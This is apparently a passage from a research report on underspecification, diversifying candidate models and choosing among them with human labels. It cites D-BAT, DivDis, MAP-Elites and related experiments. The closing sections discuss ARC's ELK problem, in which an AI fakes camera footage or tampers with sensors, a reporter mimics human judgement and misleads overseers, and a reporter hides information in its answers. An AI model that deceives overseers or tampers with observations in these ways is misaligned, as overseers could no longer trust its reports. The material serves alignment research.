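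### Why nearly independent solutions are so numerous

Exact right angles are a strict requirement, but training only penalises departures from them, so it may also allow models that are nearly at right angles. There can be many more of these.

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two lists of d random signs, each +1 or −1, is the average of d products, which are also random signs. Most of these cancel out, so the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, or about 0.02 with 2,048 dimensions.

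A standard inequality (Hoeffding's) turns this into a count. The chance that the cosine is larger than ε in size is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). A collection of N directions has fewer than N²/2 pairs. If N is no more than e^(dε²/4), the expected number of pairs that break the limit is below one, so some collection of that size has no such pair. For a linear model with 2,048 free directions and ε = 0.2, this gives:

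- at most 2,048 changes to the weights that are exactly at right angles to one another;
- at least 780 million changes that are all within 12 degrees of a right angle to one another.

The effect is much weaker in low dimensions but still present. In 24 dimensions, at most 24 directions can all be at right angles to each other, but a known arrangement has 276 directions in which every pair has a cosine of 0.2 or −0.2.

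Teney and colleagues say that, without the on-manifold constraint, the number of models that satisfy their independence constraint grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. At any single image, this can be true only if the models' gradients may be nearly orthogonal, since the number of exactly orthogonal gradients cannot exceed the number of dimensions. They consider most of these models irrelevant because they differ only on unnatural images. Their collage results fit that view, since the best of 8 models trained with the on-manifold loss averaged 76.2% over the four tests, while the best of 1,024 trained without it averaged 71.9%. A different version of the independence loss reached 79.2% with 128 models, so the form of the loss mattered more than the number of models.

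They found something similar when models answered yes-or-no questions about photographs, using 2,048 image features as input. On a test that contains the rarer answers, the best of 3 ordinary models scored 66.5%. With the independence loss, the best of 3 scored 67.1% and the best of 16 scored 69.6%. Adding the on-manifold loss, which restricts the search to natural variation, raised these scores to 72.5% and 71.5%. This helped more than increasing the number of models from 3 to 16.

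### The bias of trained networks towards simple functions

Inductive bias narrows the alternatives further. Neural networks tend to learn the easiest cue first, which is known as simplicity bias. If training reaches mostly simple functions, it will never produce the vast majority of the qⁿ labellings.

The losses that push hypotheses apart could in principle override this bias and produce arbitrary labellings. To test whether they do, Benoit and colleagues used the agreement score, which measures how often two networks trained on the same labelling from different random starting weights agree on new images. The networks agree often when the labelling follows a pattern that the architecture learns easily, and less when the labels are arbitrary, because the networks then have no common pattern to extend.

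For the test, the researchers divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two groups of five. In the training data, a spurious labelling matched the true one on every image. The true labelling had an agreement score of 0.83, close to the scores of hypotheses found by D-BAT (0.82) and DivDis (0.81). Labellings that were random outside the training data scored 0.63. The two diversification methods had therefore produced patterned alternatives that networks learn about as easily as the true labelling.

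These alternatives were still mostly wrong. Their accuracy on new images was 60.1% for D-BAT and 57.3% for DivDis, where guessing gives 50%. Benoit and colleagues build on earlier work by Atanov and colleagues that helps explain this. Atanov and colleagues found many labellings of CIFAR-10 that have high agreement scores but do not match any human category. Simplicity bias removes most arbitrary labellings, but many easily learned ones remain, and the bias does not favour the one people want.

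### Training more hypotheses

If there are few realistic alternatives, a modest increase in the number of hypotheses should improve the chance of finding the right one. Benoit and colleagues tested this on Office-Home and on the version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird in training. They used networks that had ranked second in an earlier comparison, to see whether extra hypotheses would close the gap to the best network. They assumed perfect selection, so each figure in the table is the accuracy of the best hypothesis found, measured on the worst group for Waterbirds. The last column shows the best network's accuracy with only two hypotheses.

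| Dataset and method | 2 hypotheses | 3 | 4 | 5 | Best network, 2 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

Adding hypotheses brought no meaningful gain. D-BAT trains its models one after another and keeps the earlier ones, so adding models cannot lower its best result. On Waterbirds, its third, fourth and fifth models each scored about 45%, well below the second. DivDis trains all its heads together, and on Office-Home its best head became slightly worse as the number of heads grew.

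On Waterbirds, the accuracy of the best DivDis head clearly fell as the number of heads rose to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that training stops minimising the diversity loss properly beyond about eight heads. The loss is an average over all pairs of heads, and 64 heads form 2,016 pairs, so two heads that have become identical barely change it. Benoit and colleagues suggest that penalising the most similar pair might work better. They did not try 64 hypotheses with D-BAT because of the compute required.

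These results are weak evidence about how many realistic alternatives exist. The spurious correlation in Waterbirds involves two main cues, the bird and the background, so a third head may have had little left to learn. The failure at 64 heads may come from the loss function. Lee and colleagues used four heads on the collages, which have four cues, and the heads still barely learned the last cue. The results do show that current methods cannot cover more alternatives simply by using more computation.

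### Listing every decision tree

For some simple model classes, a computer can list the whole near-optimal set. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends in a leaf that gives the answer. If all features in the data are yes-or-no and the number of leaves is kept small, there are finitely many trees. Singh and Castillo (2026) note in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that exact enumeration is feasible for small decision trees and sets of rules, but that researchers have to sample for neural networks.

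Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, so it can produce many slightly different models without retraining. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, used it to study networks trained to copy another model's answers. They sampled 5,000 variants of each network at each of ten dropout rates. In a task that predicts whether a person is employed, no variant at low dropout rates disagreed with the original network on more than about 5% of people. Yet between 28% and 65% of people received a different answer from at least one variant, because the variants differed from the original on different people.

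Dropout takes little compute, but all its samples are modifications of one trained network. If that network classifies animals by the background of the image, its variants will probably do the same. Retraining from scratch explores a wider range of solutions but takes more compute.

### What a small sample can measure

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) tests how well retrained models represent the full set of near-optimal models in a case where that set can be listed. On the COMPAS data, which are used to predict reoffending, an exact algorithm called TreeFarms found more than two million near-optimal decision trees. The researchers then trained 500 trees in the ordinary way, varying both the settings and the training data. Ambiguity, the share of people on whom at least two models in a collection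 disagree, was 0.52 for the full set and 0.48 for the 500 trees.

The variety of the models mattered more than their number. In an artificial task, Frohnapfel and colleagues placed half of the cases in a region where the two classes overlapped completely, so good models should split evenly on them. They trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 examples, changing only the settings and the random seed, and these trees greatly underestimated the disagreement. A collection of 200 trees, each trained on 800 examples drawn at random from the same data, came much closer to the true level.

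A sample can estimate how much models disagree without containing any particular model. Suppose that one near-optimal model in 1,000 classifies by the animal and the rest use the background. A random sample of 500 would represent the majority well, but it would have only a 39% chance of including even one of the animal models that diversification needs. Frohnapfel and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a sample showing no disagreement about a person may have missed the models that differ, although any disagreement it does show is real.

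The comparison also used test cases from the same source as the training data. High accuracy on those cases limits how far two models can disagree on them, but not how far they can disagree on new kinds of input, such as cows in the desert. The comparison with a complete list covers only small decision trees, because no complete list exists for networks.

Real sets of near-optimal models can be less varied than the worst case allows. Singh and Castillo studied scoring systems for predicting reoffending among people released from prisons in Catalonia, using records of about 17,500 releases. They derived the lowest average agreement that any finite set of models could have, and found that models with similar accuracy agreed substantially more than that minimum. Models with quite different weights often gave the same person the same prediction. Some of this agreement may arise because the researchers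 required each risk factor to count in the same direction in every model.

Samples can also miss alternatives that matter. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how scarce resources are allocated. If 25 applicants are qualified for 10 places, there are about 3.3 million equally good ways to fill them. In a case study of a healthcare programme, they sampled near-optimal models by several methods and compared the resulting selections with all the equally good ones. The models missed many less discriminatory selections and tended to reject the same people. Jain and colleagues attribute this only partly to sampling. Biases in the available data can make every near-optimal model rate some qualified people as high risks, so even a complete list of those models would include none that selects them.

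## What must be known before alternatives can be compared

If two cow classifiers fit the training photographs equally well, a researcher has to compare their answers on other inputs to tell them apart. The choice of inputs determines which differences can appear. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe DivDis's unlabelled target data as specifying "the directions of functional variation that are most important to us".

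### Differences that the target data cannot reveal

Suppose all the training and target photographs show animals in daylight. One model always classifies by the animal, while another uses the animal by day and the background by night. They give the same answer on every available photograph, so DivDis treats them as one hypothesis. Replacing one with the other leaves all three DivDis losses unchanged, and labelling more of the target photographs would not distinguish them.

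Target data can reveal a difference between models only if it is common enough to turn up in the sample. This limits the defence that target data come from the setting where people will use the model, so a difference that never appears there does no harm. If two models disagree on a share p of inputs in that setting, a random sample of n inputs contains no disagreement with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 600,000 images, about the size of the unlabelled Camelyon17 set, would almost certainly include a disagreement that affects one image in 100,000, but would have a 55% chance of missing one that affects one image in a million. Even when the sample includes a few such images, they barely change the diversity loss, which depends on averages over many inputs.

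In several DivDis experiments, the researchers knew in advance which differences they wanted. When the spurious cue always matched the label in the training data, Lee and colleagues used target data in which the two did not always match, and they say this made the problem tractable. For the collages of four pictures, they used unlabelled collages in which the four cues varied independently. Only someone who already knows the cues can build such a set. Camelyon17 required less knowledge because the unlabelled images came from another hospital and nobody had to name a cue.

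Methods that compare input gradients measure differences at the training images, so this step doesn't require target data, but they are sensitive to the format of the input. Lee and colleagues tested an early gradient method, published by Teney and others in 2021, on collages of two sizes. With 16 models, it reached 86.3% on house numbers with 16 × 16 pixel collages, but only 49.6%, or chance, at 32 × 32. DivDis with four heads scored 75.1% at the smaller size and 73.0% at the larger.

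### The spurious ratio

Target data can expose the right difference and still lead training to the wrong hypothesis, because each method looks for a particular amount of disagreement. Benoit and colleagues describe the target data by their spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which a spurious hypothesis gives the correct label:

r = share of inputs x for which h(x) = h*(x),

where h is the spurious hypothesis and h* is the true rule. For the background classifier, the ratio is 1 on the training photographs. It is 1/2 on an even mixture of both animals on both backgrounds, and 0 when every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. The ratio is simply the background classifier's accuracy, so nobody can calculate it without labels for some of the target inputs.

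Their Proposition 1 gives the ratios at which D-BAT and the sequential version of DivDis recover the true rule. The inputs are points in a square, and each hypothesis divides them with a straight line through the centre. The true rule separates left from right, and the spurious rule separates top from bottom. The training points lie only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, where both rules give the same labels. By assumption, the first model has learned the spurious rule, and the proposition identifies the line each method finds next.

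At a ratio of 0, all the unlabelled points lie in the upper-right and lower-left quarters, where the first model is always wrong. Infinitely many hypotheses disagree with it on every one of these points, including the true rule and the exact reverse of the spurious rule. Only the true rule also classifies every training point correctly, so D-BAT finds it. Sequential DivDis instead looks for a model that agrees with the first on half of the unlabelled points. The true rule agrees with the first model on none of them, so DivDis learns a diagonal line halfway between the true and spurious rules.

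At a ratio of 1/2, the unlabelled points fill the whole square. The true rule now agrees with the first model on exactly half of them, so sequential DivDis finds the true rule. D-BAT still penalizes agreement everywhere, including in the quarters where the first model is right, so its second model becomes the reverse of the spurious rule and misclassifies the training data. This happens only if the penalty for agreement outweighs the fitting loss. Benoit and colleagues gave the penalty a large weight, and their trained classifiers behaved as the proposition predicts.

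Between these ratios, the line that sequential DivDis finds differs from the true one by an angle of arctan((1 − 2r)/(1 − r)). The table shows the resulting accuracy over the whole square.

| Spurious ratio of the unlabelled data | D-BAT, second model | Sequential DivDis, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 1/4 | 50% | 83% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 100% |

In theory, D-BAT switches to the reversed rule as soon as the ratio rises above 0. In the experiments, its line turned gradually.

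### Accuracy away from the best ratio

Benoit and colleagues then tested the prediction on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. In training, 0 always appeared with a car and 1 with a truck, and the vehicle was the true cue. They varied how often the digit matched the vehicle in the unlabelled data, then tested each method's best hypothesis on an even mixture of matched and mismatched images. D-BAT did best when the two never matched, and DivDis when they matched half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these ratios, and neither retuning the weight of the diversity loss nor training more hypotheses made up for the loss. Both methods fell to chance as the match rate approached 100%, because the unlabelled data then had the same ambiguity as the training data.

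The effect was much smaller on celebrity photographs, where the label was hair colour and the spurious cue was gender. D-BAT's accuracy was 84.6% at a ratio of 0 and 82.8% at 1/2, while sequential DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1%. Each method did best at its predicted ratio, but the two methods differed by at most 3.3 points at these ratios. Both dropped to about 74% at a ratio of 1. These figures are averages over all the photographs, which can hide larger changes in small groups.

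Data from a real setting may not have a ratio near 0 or 1/2. Suppose the target photographs show equal numbers of cows and camels, and 90% of the animals stand on their usual background. The animal model and the background model then agree on 90% of the photographs. Their mutual information is about 0.37, more than half the maximum of 0.69, so DivDis penalises the pair of models it is supposed to find.

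The remedies Benoit and colleagues suggest are to estimate the ratio and mix the two methods' losses accordingly, or to collect unlabelled data with a suitable ratio. Estimating the ratio could require few labels. If the first model relies only on the spurious cue, its accuracy on 100 randomly chosen labelled inputs gives the ratio to within about 10 percentage points. Collecting data with a chosen ratio is harder because the collector has to know what the spurious cue is.

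### The choice of network

The results also depend on the network's architecture and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues ran D-BAT and DivDis with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on Office-Home and the fully correlated version of Waterbirds. The second-best combination scored 10 to 21 points below the best.

The network that worked best with DivDis on one dataset could fail on another. On Office-Home, DivDis did best (70.7%) with a vision transformer pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. On Waterbirds, the same network reached a worst-group accuracy of only 22.7%, compared with 70.5% for a ResNet-50 with the same kind of pretraining and 25.0% for a ResNet-50 without pretraining. Accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which network would work.

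Some of these gaps have little to do with diversification. On Office-Home, the two networks that did best with D-BAT were already 15 points apart after ordinary training, and D-BAT widened the gap to only 17. Waterbirds gives clearer evidence, because ordinary training left the three networks in the table close together.

| Network | Ordinary training | D-BAT, second model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% |
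| Vision transformer, pretrained with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% |

Of the three networks, the one with the highest accuracy after ordinary training gained almost nothing from D-BAT, so a user who chose by accuracy would have picked the worst network for diversification.

In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues reversed which of two networks worked better by changing the unlabelled data. The task was again to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of classes. They compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network of fully connected layers, with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. For each network, they chose a spurious labelling that it learns more readily than the true one. The training set contained about 12,000 images on which both spurious labellings were correct. They then trained D-BAT with two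 different sets of about 24,000 unlabelled images.

| Unlabelled images | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's spurious labelling is always wrong, and ResNet-18's is right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The MLP's spurious labelling is right half the time, and ResNet-18's is always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The first model that D-BAT trains learns the spurious labelling that suits its architecture. The same images therefore had a spurious ratio of 0 for one network and 1/2 for the other, so a user would have to know which cue a particular network learns first.

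The researchers built this case deliberately, with full knowledge of both networks, and compare it to an adversarial attack. The test images changed along with the unlabelled ones because both came from the same distribution. The reversal was weaker when a vision transformer replaced the MLP. The transformer led 76.4% to 58.1% on the data that favoured it and trailed 68.1% to 79.0% on the data that favoured ResNet-18.

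### Naming the differences in quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search is a family of evolutionary algorithms that look for many good solutions of different kinds. Engineers use it for tasks such as designing robots, and they usually want the whole collection instead of one correct solution. They still have to define what makes two solutions different, and most of these algorithms require them to do so explicitly with behaviour descriptors, which are numbers that characterise each solution.

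*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, a widely used algorithm. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few descriptors, such as its height and weight. The algorithm divides the range of each descriptor into bins, which together form a grid of cells. It starts with random designs, then repeatedly picks one from the grid, alters a copy at random and measures the result. The new design enters the cell for its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower design.

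Mouret and Clune note that many designs, perhaps infinitely many, can belong to the same cell. If the descriptors are height and weight, a walking robot and a rolling robot of the same size share a cell, and the algorithm discards the slower one. The difference in how they move doesn't affect which cell they belong to unless the user adds a descriptor for it.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. With 10 bins per descriptor, 2 descriptors give 100 cells and 10 give ten billion. Trying one design for each of those ten billion cells would take about 116 days at a thousand evaluations per second. *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (2020), which designs rooms for video games, uses a grid that has 25 cells with two descriptors and 78,125 with seven. The extra descriptors were still useful at that scale, as the search with seven explored 51.7% of the space on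 the paper's measure, compared with 38.7% and 43% for two searches that each used a single pair.

*Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) describes a variant, CVT-MAP-Elites, that limits the computing resources needed by fixing the number of cells in advance. However, the cells become coarser as descriptors are added. With 10 descriptors, 10,000 cells amount to only about 2.5 bins per descriptor.

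Giving equal weight to every conceivable descriptor does not avoid the choice either, because diversity can be measured only when some descriptors count for more than others. If every way of answering "yes" or "no" for each of four behaviours is a descriptor, there are 2⁴ = 16 descriptors, and any two behaviours receive different answers on exactly 8. Every pair is therefore equally different, and no collection of a given size is more diverse than another. This is a case of the "ugly duckling theorem" of the physicist Satosi Watanabe.

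### Learning the descriptors from data

An algorithm could learn the descriptors instead. Grillotti and Cully's algorithm, AURORA, records raw sensor data from each robot and trains an encoder to compress the data into a few numbers, which serve as descriptors. It alternates between searching for new behaviours and retraining the encoder on the behaviours found so far. It can add a new behaviour to the collection if the behaviour's descriptors are far enough from those of its nearest neighbour. It adjusts this minimum distance to keep the collection near a size that the user sets.

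In three simulated tasks, AURORA produced collections that were similar to those from hand-written descriptors but varied in more ways. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) also reports very little loss of performance compared with MAP-Elites. These results are good evidence that users do not always have to write the descriptors themselves.

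But researchers still have to decide what to record. In AURORA's maze task, the sensor data were a single overhead image from the end of each run. The image shows only where the robot stopped, so two routes to the same place produce identical data, and no encoder could separate them. In the air-hockey task, where a robotic arm pushes a puck, the researchers recorded the puck's position at 50 moments. AURORA could then distinguish different paths to the same final position, whereas the hand-written descriptor ignored differences in path.

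In all three tasks, the sensor data was enough to work out the hand-written descriptor, so the experiments did not test what happens when the data omits the feature that matters. Grillotti and Cully also used the hand-written descriptors to judge success, by counting how many cells of a 40 × 40 grid each collection filled. Without such a descriptor, it would have been harder to tell whether the learned descriptors had captured anything useful.

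The encoder is itself biased toward certain features. An autoencoder, which AURORA can use, learns to reconstruct its input from a few numbers, so it tends to keep features that affect much of the image. It could easily drop a small detail such as the drain in a chest X-ray, even though that detail distinguishes a sound classifier from a faulty one.

### Asking a language model to judge diversity

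Some differences are easy to name but hard to measure with a formula, such as whether a story is a romance or a horror story. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses a language model to measure them. New texts are written by a language model that imitates examples from a grid, and a language model then rates each text's quality and places it in a cell. For opinion pieces, the model is asked whether the text is positive or negative, and the probabilities of the two answers determine where the text goes on the grid.

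The researchers tested this on opinions about plant-based food, stories about a spy and a politician, and poems. The method filled more of the grid with high-quality texts than searches that did not aim for diversity, and human readers agreed reasonably well with the model's ratings.

The language model replaced a formula for measuring each dimension, but people still chose the dimensions, which for the stories were genre and ending. They also chose three starting examples for each task to span the intended range, and set the bin boundaries by hand. Equal bins worked poorly because equal steps in the model's scores did not match equal changes in how the texts read. Two horror stories with equally tragic endings would still compete for the same cell, even if the spy narrated one and the politician the other, because the narrator was not one of the dimensions.

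## How people choose among the alternatives

After diversification produces several hypotheses, the user has to choose one, a step called disambiguation. This usually means asking a person to label a few more inputs.

### Labels for disputed inputs

In most of their experiments, Lee and colleagues use a procedure called active querying, which has three steps:

1. For every target input x, add up the differences between the heads' predictions, D(x) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|.
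2. Ask a person to label the m inputs with the largest totals.
3. Measure each head's accuracy on these labels and keep the most accurate head.

The first step ranks images of cows on sand and camels on grass highest, because the animal model and the background model disagree about them. With more than two heads, total disagreement is largest when the heads split evenly. If four heads each give a definite answer, a 2–2 split has four disagreeing pairs, while a 3–1 split has three. Asking about an example that splits the heads evenly is also most useful, because either answer counts against half of them.

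People can also choose among the heads by random querying, in which a person labels a random sample of the target data. The sample does not depend on the heads, so it can be labeled before training. But labels on inputs where the heads agree do not help a person choose between them. If two heads disagree on 1% of the target inputs, a person has to label 100 random inputs on average to find one where they differ.

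In the MNIST-CIFAR task, each image pairs a handwritten digit with a car or truck. Lee and colleagues identified the better of two heads on this task with one actively chosen label, or with 32 randomly chosen ones. They used 16 actively chosen labels in most of their other experiments.

Choosing between two heads with a single label can select the worse one, because even the better head makes mistakes. Suppose the better head is right on three quarters of the inputs where the two disagree. Labelling one of those inputs, chosen at random, would then select the worse head a quarter of the time. If the errors are independent, taking the majority over 15 such inputs selects the better head about 98% of the time.

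On the fully correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two methods that train on the extra labels instead of using them to choose among alternatives. One method added the newly labelled photographs, all from the groups missing in training, to the training set. The other, deep feature reweighting, retrained only the network's last layer on an equal number of photographs from each group. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128.

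Only DivDis had also trained on unlabelled target photographs, as in the comparison with the ordinary ensemble. But someone had to know the groups to pick the photographs for the other methods, which active querying does not require.

### How the number of labels grows

Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the number of randomly chosen labels that is enough to find the best head. Let N be the number of heads, Δ the gap between the error rates of the best two, and δ the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one. The bound is

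m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ².

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to differ from the true average. With m labels, the chance that one head's measured error is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2e^(−mΔ²/2). The chance that this happens to any of the N heads is at most N times as large. If it happens to none of them, the best head still has the lowest measured error. Setting 2N e^(−mΔ²/2) equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound. The table shows its value for a 5% chance of error.

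| Number of heads | Labels if Δ = 0.5 | Labels if Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 877 |
| 64 | 63 | 1,570 |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 196 | 4,897 |

The number of labels needed depends far more on the gap between the top two heads than on the number of heads. Going from two heads to a billion multiplies the labels by less than six. However, choosing the wrong head does less harm when the gap is small. The same proof shows that, with the number of labels in the last column, the chosen head's error rate will probably be at most 10 percentage points above the best head's, however close the top two are.

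Choosing which examples to label can reduce the number of labels needed. If every answer is correct and eliminates half of the remaining candidates, 30 labels are enough to choose among 2³⁰ candidates. A person could give those labels in a few minutes, but training all the candidates would take one machine about 122,000 years if each took an hour.

This asymmetry is the main attraction of disambiguation, but it has limits. Finding a question that divides the candidates evenly means running all of them on the available inputs, so the computer still does a large share of the work. DivDis also picks its m questions in one batch, without ranking the inputs again after each answer. Several questions may therefore divide the candidates in the same way, in which case the later answers rule out no more of them.

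The logarithm can also be misleading. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n photographs, and each correct label eliminates half of those that remain, so the user finds the right labelling only by labelling every photograph. The same is true of the 2³⁰ functions in the five-cue example, which differ only in how they label 30 combinations of cues. Choosing saves work only if earlier assumptions have reduced the candidates to far fewer than the possible labellings.

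### Heat maps and written corrections

A person can sometimes choose a head without labelling any target input. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's prediction, to two heads trained on the MNIST-CIFAR task. Both heads predicted the same label for a training image, but one head's heat map covered the digit and the other's covered the vehicle. The researchers knew that the vehicle was the true cue, so this one image was enough to choose between the heads. Six more images showed the difference just as clearly. Lee and colleagues suggest that a program could make the comparison for datasets that already mark each object's position.

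With heat maps, a person can choose among the heads without an input on which the heads disagree, such as a photo of a cow in the desert, but they have to know which part of the image should matter. The method also works best when the cues are in different parts of the image. If one head used the shape of an animal and another used the texture of its coat, their heat maps could look the same.

A written correction can cover many cases at once. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that corrects a model using a user's short written description of a pattern in its mistakes. In user studies, non-experts described such patterns well enough to raise worst-case performance on two datasets. In a case study on ImageNet, the researchers used the system to find 31 previously unknown groups of images on which a model did poorly and to correct its mistakes on them.

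In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022), Murty, Manning and colleagues had developers write rules for a language model, such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". The model learns to judge whether a rule applies to a text and, separately, how to use it. Adding between one and seven rules raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 percentage points on different parts of a review collection. Further training could take as many as 100 labelled examples to match a small set of rules.

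Both systems correct a single model, but the same kind of sentence could help people choose among several. "The model calls every animal on grass a cow" counts against the model that relies on the background, on every photograph. A person has to notice the pattern to write that sentence, but can label a photograph of a cow without knowing why the heads disagree.

### When the person's answer is wrong

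Selection fails if the right hypothesis is missing, if no available input separates it from the others, or if the person answers incorrectly.

Asking several people the same question can correct occasional mistakes. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 30 questions that each halve the list of candidates will keep the right one only 21% of the time. Asking five people each question and taking the majority answer raises this to about 97%, but it requires 150 answers and doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake.

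Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe such a case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. In their example of the problem, now known as ELK, an AI system operates a vault to protect a diamond. A trained network, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture.

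To predict the false picture, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second head, the reporter, which uses that internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on situations that people understand well enough to label with confidence.

Two very different reporters fit this training data. Let z be the predictor's internal state, v the predicted video and a the series of actions. The direct translator computes T(z), which expresses in human terms what the predictor represents about the room. The human simulator computes H(v, a), which is what a person would conclude from seeing the video and the actions.

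| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | present | present | present |
| A thief takes it in full view | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief takes it and the camera convincingly shows it in place | gone | present | present |

The training data contain only situations like the top two rows, so both reporters have the same loss. Inductive bias decides which one training produces, and Christiano and colleagues say the outcome is not obvious. Active querying would make the problem worse. If both reporters were heads of a DivDis network, the procedure would select situations like the bottom row for a person to label, because the heads disagree only there. The person would answer "present", and the procedure would keep the human simulator.

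### Better labels for the reporter

An obvious response is to produce labels more accurate than an observer's judgement. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to deceive the observers and then label what really happened. Suppose people could find a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them, while an observer checks only for three others and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer then gets the label wrong, but the direct translator gets it right.

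This rules out one human simulator, but a reporter could still imitate a tireless person who checks for all hundred flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels but miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants could help people understand more, as in the AI-assisted oversight discussed later in this report. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants are honest and competent. Even so, gradient descent may give the predictor some knowledge much more efficiently than people and their assistants could acquire it by doing science. A reporter could then imitate the best-informed person the available computing budget can produce and still fail on attacks beyond that person's understanding.

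Another proposal is to have a computer search for the model of the world that makes the best predictions, and have people adopt it. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case people who used it could predict the video but would not know how to answer the question about the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Their argument therefore shows only that human labels do not guarantee an honest reporter, and does not estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that training would favour direct translation, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

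### Favouring the honest reporter without labels

Christiano and colleagues propose several penalties on how the reporters work, meant to separate the two when labels cannot. They also give a counterexample to each.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a full model of human reasoning | The predictor may be so large that translating from it is even more complex |
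| Computing time | The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done | The training questions may require little work to simulate |
| Use of late stages of the predictor's computation | The simulator needs the finished video | It may be clear that nobody will notice a theft before it is clear whether the theft will happen |
| Compatibility with many predictors | The translator depends on the details of one predictor | The simulator can check for the expected predictor and answer nonsense with any other |

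Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computing time than complexity, because they could not rule out a training set with questions hard enough to make direct translation faster than simulating a human. They also suggest comparing answers across situations. If a reporter describes tampering when people can see it, but not in a nearly identical case when they cannot, it is probably simulating a human. However, they point out that a bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent.

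In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited others to propose solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals and 32 prizes. A proposal could win by overcoming the counterexamples ARC had published so far, so a prize did not mean the problem was solved. The post gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of entries.

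One family of methods diversifies the reporters by giving each a different random part of the predictor's internal state, in the hope that some parts allow direct translation but not human simulation. The Alignment Research Center replies that simulation may need much less of the internal state than translation does. If so, almost any part large enough for an honest reporter would also be large enough for a human simulator, and someone would still have to tell the reporters apart.

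Another family of methods relies on the idea that a small change in the world should usually produce a small change in an honest answer. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. The thief repeats the theft with a faster screen each time, until the screen goes up between two frames and the video no longer shows it rising. The human simulator's answer then jumps from "gone" to "present", while the direct translator's does not. But penalising such jumps in training requires a measure of how much the world has changed, which the predictor's internal state may not provide. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes its meaning.

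In the prize-winning proposal from Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, the predictor has to rely on the reporter's output for its predictions. A human simulator would pass on less information than a direct translator, so the predictions would be worse in situations that require more than human understanding. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that hides extra information in its answers. Restricting the wording and requiring consistency would make this harder, but the reporter could still encode the information in details that people cannot check, such as events on the far side of the moon, or even whether tampering has occurred.

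### Concept extrapolation

The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong addresses the same difficulty with concept extrapolation, which his *concept extrapolation key posts* defines as taking a concept or goal from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. A 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, gives the example of a system that recognises hot dogs and encounters a new combination of sausage and bread. Armstrong argues that training data are always insufficient, so an AI system has to extrapolate its key concepts. He considers the ability to do so necessary, and almost sufficient, for aligning AI systems with human values.

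The proposal is to generate the main ways a concept could extend beyond the training data, then choose among them, for instance by asking people. This applies diversification and disambiguation to goals. In the vault example, "protect the diamond" could mean keeping the diamond in the room or keeping its image on the camera.

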